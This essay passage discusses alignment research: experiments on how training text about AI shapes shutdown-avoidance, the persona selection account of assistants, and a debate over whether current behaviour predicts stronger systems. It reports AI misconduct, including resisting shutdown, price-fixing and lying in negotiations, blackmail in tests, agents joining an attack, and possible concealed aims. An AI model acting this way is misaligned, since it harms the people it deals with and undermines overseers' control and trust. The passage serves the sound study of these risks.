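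Training data also includes what people have written about how AI systems will behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects models. The researchers trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI in their training data. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on the same text with most discussion of AI and of hostile nonhuman intelligences filtered out, which removed a little over 9 per cent of the data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AI systems facing serious decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

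Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. The bad action would typically help an AI keep its goals, gain resources or avoid shutdown. The invented documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the other 1,503 were new. The table gives the percentage of bad choices.

| What the model read | Situations like those in the documents | New situations |
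|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text plus stories of bad AI | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text plus stories of good AI | 9 | 6 |

A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent is not evidence of a strong tendency to seek survival or power. Training on extra stories of bad AI made no difference in new situations. Training on stories of good AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations and persisted after further training of the usual kind. After that training, and with a reminder to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time and the model trained on good stories 9 per cent. Oddly, the model trained on extra bad stories now made the bad choice less often than the ordinary one.

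These were small models, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing an answer is easier than carrying out a plan. But the experiment shows why instrumental convergence is hard to test on language models. Their training text includes Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments and many retellings of them. A model that resists shutdown may have inferred that it can't finish its task once it is off, or it may be imitating the AI systems described in its training text. People who predicted the behaviour may therefore have cued it, as Clever Hans's questioners unknowingly cued the horse.

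Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. They think it extremely implausible that anything in its training rewarded that goal. The model seems to have supplied the kind of secret goal that an AI in a story would have.

### The assistant as a character

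Marks and colleagues at Anthropic explain such results with what they call the persona selection model. To predict human writing well, a network has to represent the people and characters in it, including what they want and how they talk, so it learns to simulate many characters during pretraining. Later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

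This account explains emergent misalignment naturally. Someone who hides security flaws in another person's code is probably malicious, so training on such examples makes a malicious Assistant more likely, whereas writing insecure code on request shows only obedience. Other researchers had found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controlled emergent misalignment and also appeared when the network processed quotations from morally questionable characters. The account would also explain why a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver an order in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for the public, accepts as partly true the simpler explanation that developers train assistants to sound like people.

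Some behaviour looks much less like a character's. Models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, changed their answer to 3 + 5 within a few lines, and complied with harmful requests when someone added a meaningless string of words. Marks and colleagues reply that the network is portraying the Assistant badly, just as an author who is wrong about the boiling point of water will write a scientist who is wrong about it too. Replies like this are reasonable individually, but together they make the account hard to refute. Marks and colleagues do say that text in the Assistant's lines would count against the account if it served some purpose other than portraying the Assistant.

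They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to maximise profits in a simulated business, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Those could be the choices of a ruthless character, or they could come from something in the network that has its own aims and uses the character as a mask. The opposite extreme view is that the network has no aims and only computes what the character would do.

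If the account is mostly right, current assistants are a sample of the characters that people have written about, adjusted by a few companies. Their behaviour, good or bad, would then be poor evidence about most possible minds, but much better evidence about future systems that people build in the same way.

### Whether stronger systems will resemble them

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat arguments about AI behaviour turn out to be wrong. He mainly disputed the argument that training on many tasks will inevitably teach a system to seek power. He thought it wrongly assumed that a system pursues a single narrow goal, whereas real models seem to have absorbed many humanlike motives from their training text. He still thought a model might turn destructive for odder reasons,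 such as imitating the rebellious machines of science fiction or taking a moral idea to an extreme.

The results so far support his point about neat arguments, which also applies to reassuring ones. Fish did not foresee the spiritual conversations, and AISI did not foresee that agents trained to behave well would deceive a stranger. Neither result would have followed from a general view of what minds want.

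Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the behaviour of current systems is much evidence about the systems they fear. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, but their methods have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. A system with few options may behave well only because nothing else would succeed. This is a serious objection to treating present good behaviour as proof of future safety. By the same reasoning, a high rate of blackmail by models in a test set at a fictional company is weak evidence about a superintelligence, so the objection is in some tension with their use of such incidents as support.

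Carlsmith's essay on how human-like safe motives need to be suggests a narrower question, which is whether a system still rejects harmful options when they would work. If strange motives can be safe, this matters more than whether the system resembles a person. The July agents had recognisably human traits, including excitement, loyalty and a sense of fairness towards one another, but most of those on the message board still joined the attack. These traits didn't prevent the harm, though this doesn't show that they caused it.

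These readings lead to different predictions about what happens when developers correct a fault. Suppose OpenAI trains its agents not to repeat what they did in July, and outsiders then give them unfamiliar impossible tasks. If the fault was specific and fixable, as Amodei's view suggests, misconduct should be rare in the new tasks too. If training mostly controls behaviour in situations like those in training, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the agents should behave well in familiar tasks but misbehave again in unfamiliar ones. The most important question would be whether the gap between misconduct rates in familiar and unfamiliar tasks widened in more capable models.

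To test the influence of stories, researchers could repeat the experiment by Tice and colleagues with a model able to carry out long tasks, removing both fiction about AI and the theoretical arguments about survival and power from its training data. If the model still protected itself whenever that helped with its task, but not otherwise, instrumental reasoning would be the better explanation. If the behaviour largely vanished, earlier models had probably been acting out a role learned from those texts.

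A hidden aim should also produce behaviour that playing a character wouldn't explain. A model with such an aim might accept worse results on unrelated tasks to bring about the same further outcome each time, even though no human in its position would care about that outcome. Finding this repeatedly would be strong evidence against the persona account and for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. The agents in July seem to have aimed mainly to pass their test, as we would expect if they had no hidden aim. But a model patiently concealing an aim might behave the same way, so their conduct is only slight evidence that they had none.

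According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out, among other things, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether it emerged suddenly. Behaviour that could be traced to particular training runs would be easier to correct, while a sudden change would make today's systems a poorer guide to the next ones. METR could not pursue these questions in July's case because its agreement with OpenAI excluded them.
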